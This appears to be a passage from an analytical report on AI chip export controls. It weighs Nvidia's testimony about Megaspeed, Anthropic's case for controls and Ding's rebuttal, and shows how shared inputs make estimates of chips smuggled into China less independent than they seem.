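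That may be true, but Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed by June 2025, when it stopped selling to the company. Huang said that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes during inspections of its data centres. A supplier that can't see inside every box may honestly report finding no evidence of missing chips, but that is only weak evidence that none are missing. Huang was also not impartial, having had an affair with a Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. He denies giving her sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

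The smuggling estimates include 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, a figure that depends on Nvidia's own catalogue. If Nvidia left out the chips in the uninspected boxes, some of the 50,000 may never have left Malaysia.

Huang's admission deserves more weight than the denials because it goes against Nvidia's commercial interest. But he gave no quantities, and he told senators that he, like them, was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media. His testimony may therefore not be independent of the press reports and indictments that analysts already use.

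Two days earlier, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The count doesn't show how much he knew, and the committees that chose to publish it are investigating his company. Senators have their own aims too. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren accuses Huang and also promises to fight for tougher regulation of AI.

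### Anthropic's case for controls

American AI developers have a different commercial interest, because limits on chips hold back their Chinese competitors. Anthropic has been especially active in arguing for such limits. Its head of national security, Chhabra, addressed a Senate subcommittee about competition with China in *Statement for the Record* (2025). Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out the company's position at length.

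It considers compute the most important input to AI and the one in which the United States and its allies lead most clearly. It says Chinese labs remain only months behind because they have excellent researchers, obtain restricted chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and distil American models. If Washington closed those routes, it says, the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

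Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting that lead. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI to automate repression and strengthen its army. It also argues that companies in a close race would take fewer safety precautions, and that the United States could negotiate with China on safety more effectively if it were well ahead.

Anthropic answers two common objections to export controls. The first is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that they need compute for the experiments that lead to such methods. The second is that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers still lag far behind.

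Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who call the shortage of compute a major constraint, and suggests that officials and state media call the controls futile to influence Washington. The executives also have an interest in what they say, since they want more chips.

Public chip counts support Anthropic's claim of a large American lead in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but this appears to be the Council on Foreign Relations' projection, so it shouldn't count as another independent estimate. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead has much less support, because the company doesn't show how it arrived at the range.

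### Ding's reply

On 26 May, Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, challenged seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper and compared its certainty to religious dogma. His main objection concerns speed. Anthropic thinks an army could field a new AI capability within weeks, but Ding found in his research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that the effects on armies and economies took decades. If AI takes ten years or more to alter national power, a short lead is worth less and the long-term drawbacks of controls matter more, including that they may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips.

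Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the idea of two separate national AI systems, since American companies such as Perplexity offer Chinese models.

He concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to what a powerful hacking model finds, and that chip controls might be worth the harm they do to cooperation on safety.

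Ding's claim that Anthropic has moved its forecast for transformative AI from 2026–27 to 2028 is a weaker criticism. Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier date. A reader also objected that Ding dismisses the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Ding does discuss it, but mainly through an OpenAI software project with three engineers, which is weak evidence about how fast an economy or army could change.

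Most of Ding's objections concern what a lead in AI would accomplish, not how many chips China has, so a reader could accept Anthropic's compute figures and still oppose its policies. Ding has an intellectual stake in the dispute because his book is about the slow spread of technology. He also says that many people who could criticise the paper well now work for Anthropic or hope to. He names nobody, so the claim is hard to check. If he is right, a shortage of published criticism is poor evidence that experts agree.

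The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also attacked Anthropic. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objects to a technology company advising Washington on how to contain China. That passage explicitly sets aside the merits of the proposals, so it gives readers no reason to revise Anthropic's figures.

### Estimates that share inputs

In 2024 Brussee and von Carnap predicted that foreign discussion of China would depend on a narrower set of evidence as sources closed. Estimates of China's chips already rely on a narrow set of evidence, partly because so few people produce such estimates.

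| Estimate | Inputs from other estimates | Press and court evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, legal imports | Epoch AI's sales data | – |
| ChinaTalk, Huawei chips | Epoch AI's data | – |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling | Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 | Financial Times report and Supermicro indictment for 2025 |
| Epoch AI, smuggling measured by resale | Grunewald and Fist's number of sellers in 2024 and chips per seller | The same Financial Times report |
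| Epoch AI, smuggling measured by diversion | – | Supermicro indictment, for half of the alleged H100e |

Epoch AI's data and Grunewald and Fist's work at CNAS are the sources for 72% of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The similar total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report therefore rests largely on the same data. ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's figure for the world's total compute when it says that China has access to about an eighth of it.

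An error in a shared input affects several estimates at once. If half the shops that journalists counted in 2024 had no chips to sell, Grunewald and Fist's estimate would be about twice the true figure. ChinaTalk's figure for that year and Epoch AI's resale estimate would be wrong by the same proportion, so the three would still agree with each other.

The Supermicro indictment has a similar effect on two estimates. If a court found that none of the servers in the indictment had reached China, the result of a simplified version of Epoch AI's diversion calculation would fall from about 613,000 H100e to 274,000. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 would presumably return to its level before the indictment.

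A standard formula shows how much agreement is worth when errors overlap:

equivalent number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of estimates, assumed to be equally accurate, and r is the correlation between their errors. Three estimates count as three if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 1.15 if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for the smuggling estimates, but it is probably well above zero because they share so many inputs.

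The estimators also read each other's work. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for their feedback. This feedback catches mistakes, but it can make estimates converge without any new evidence about the number of chips.
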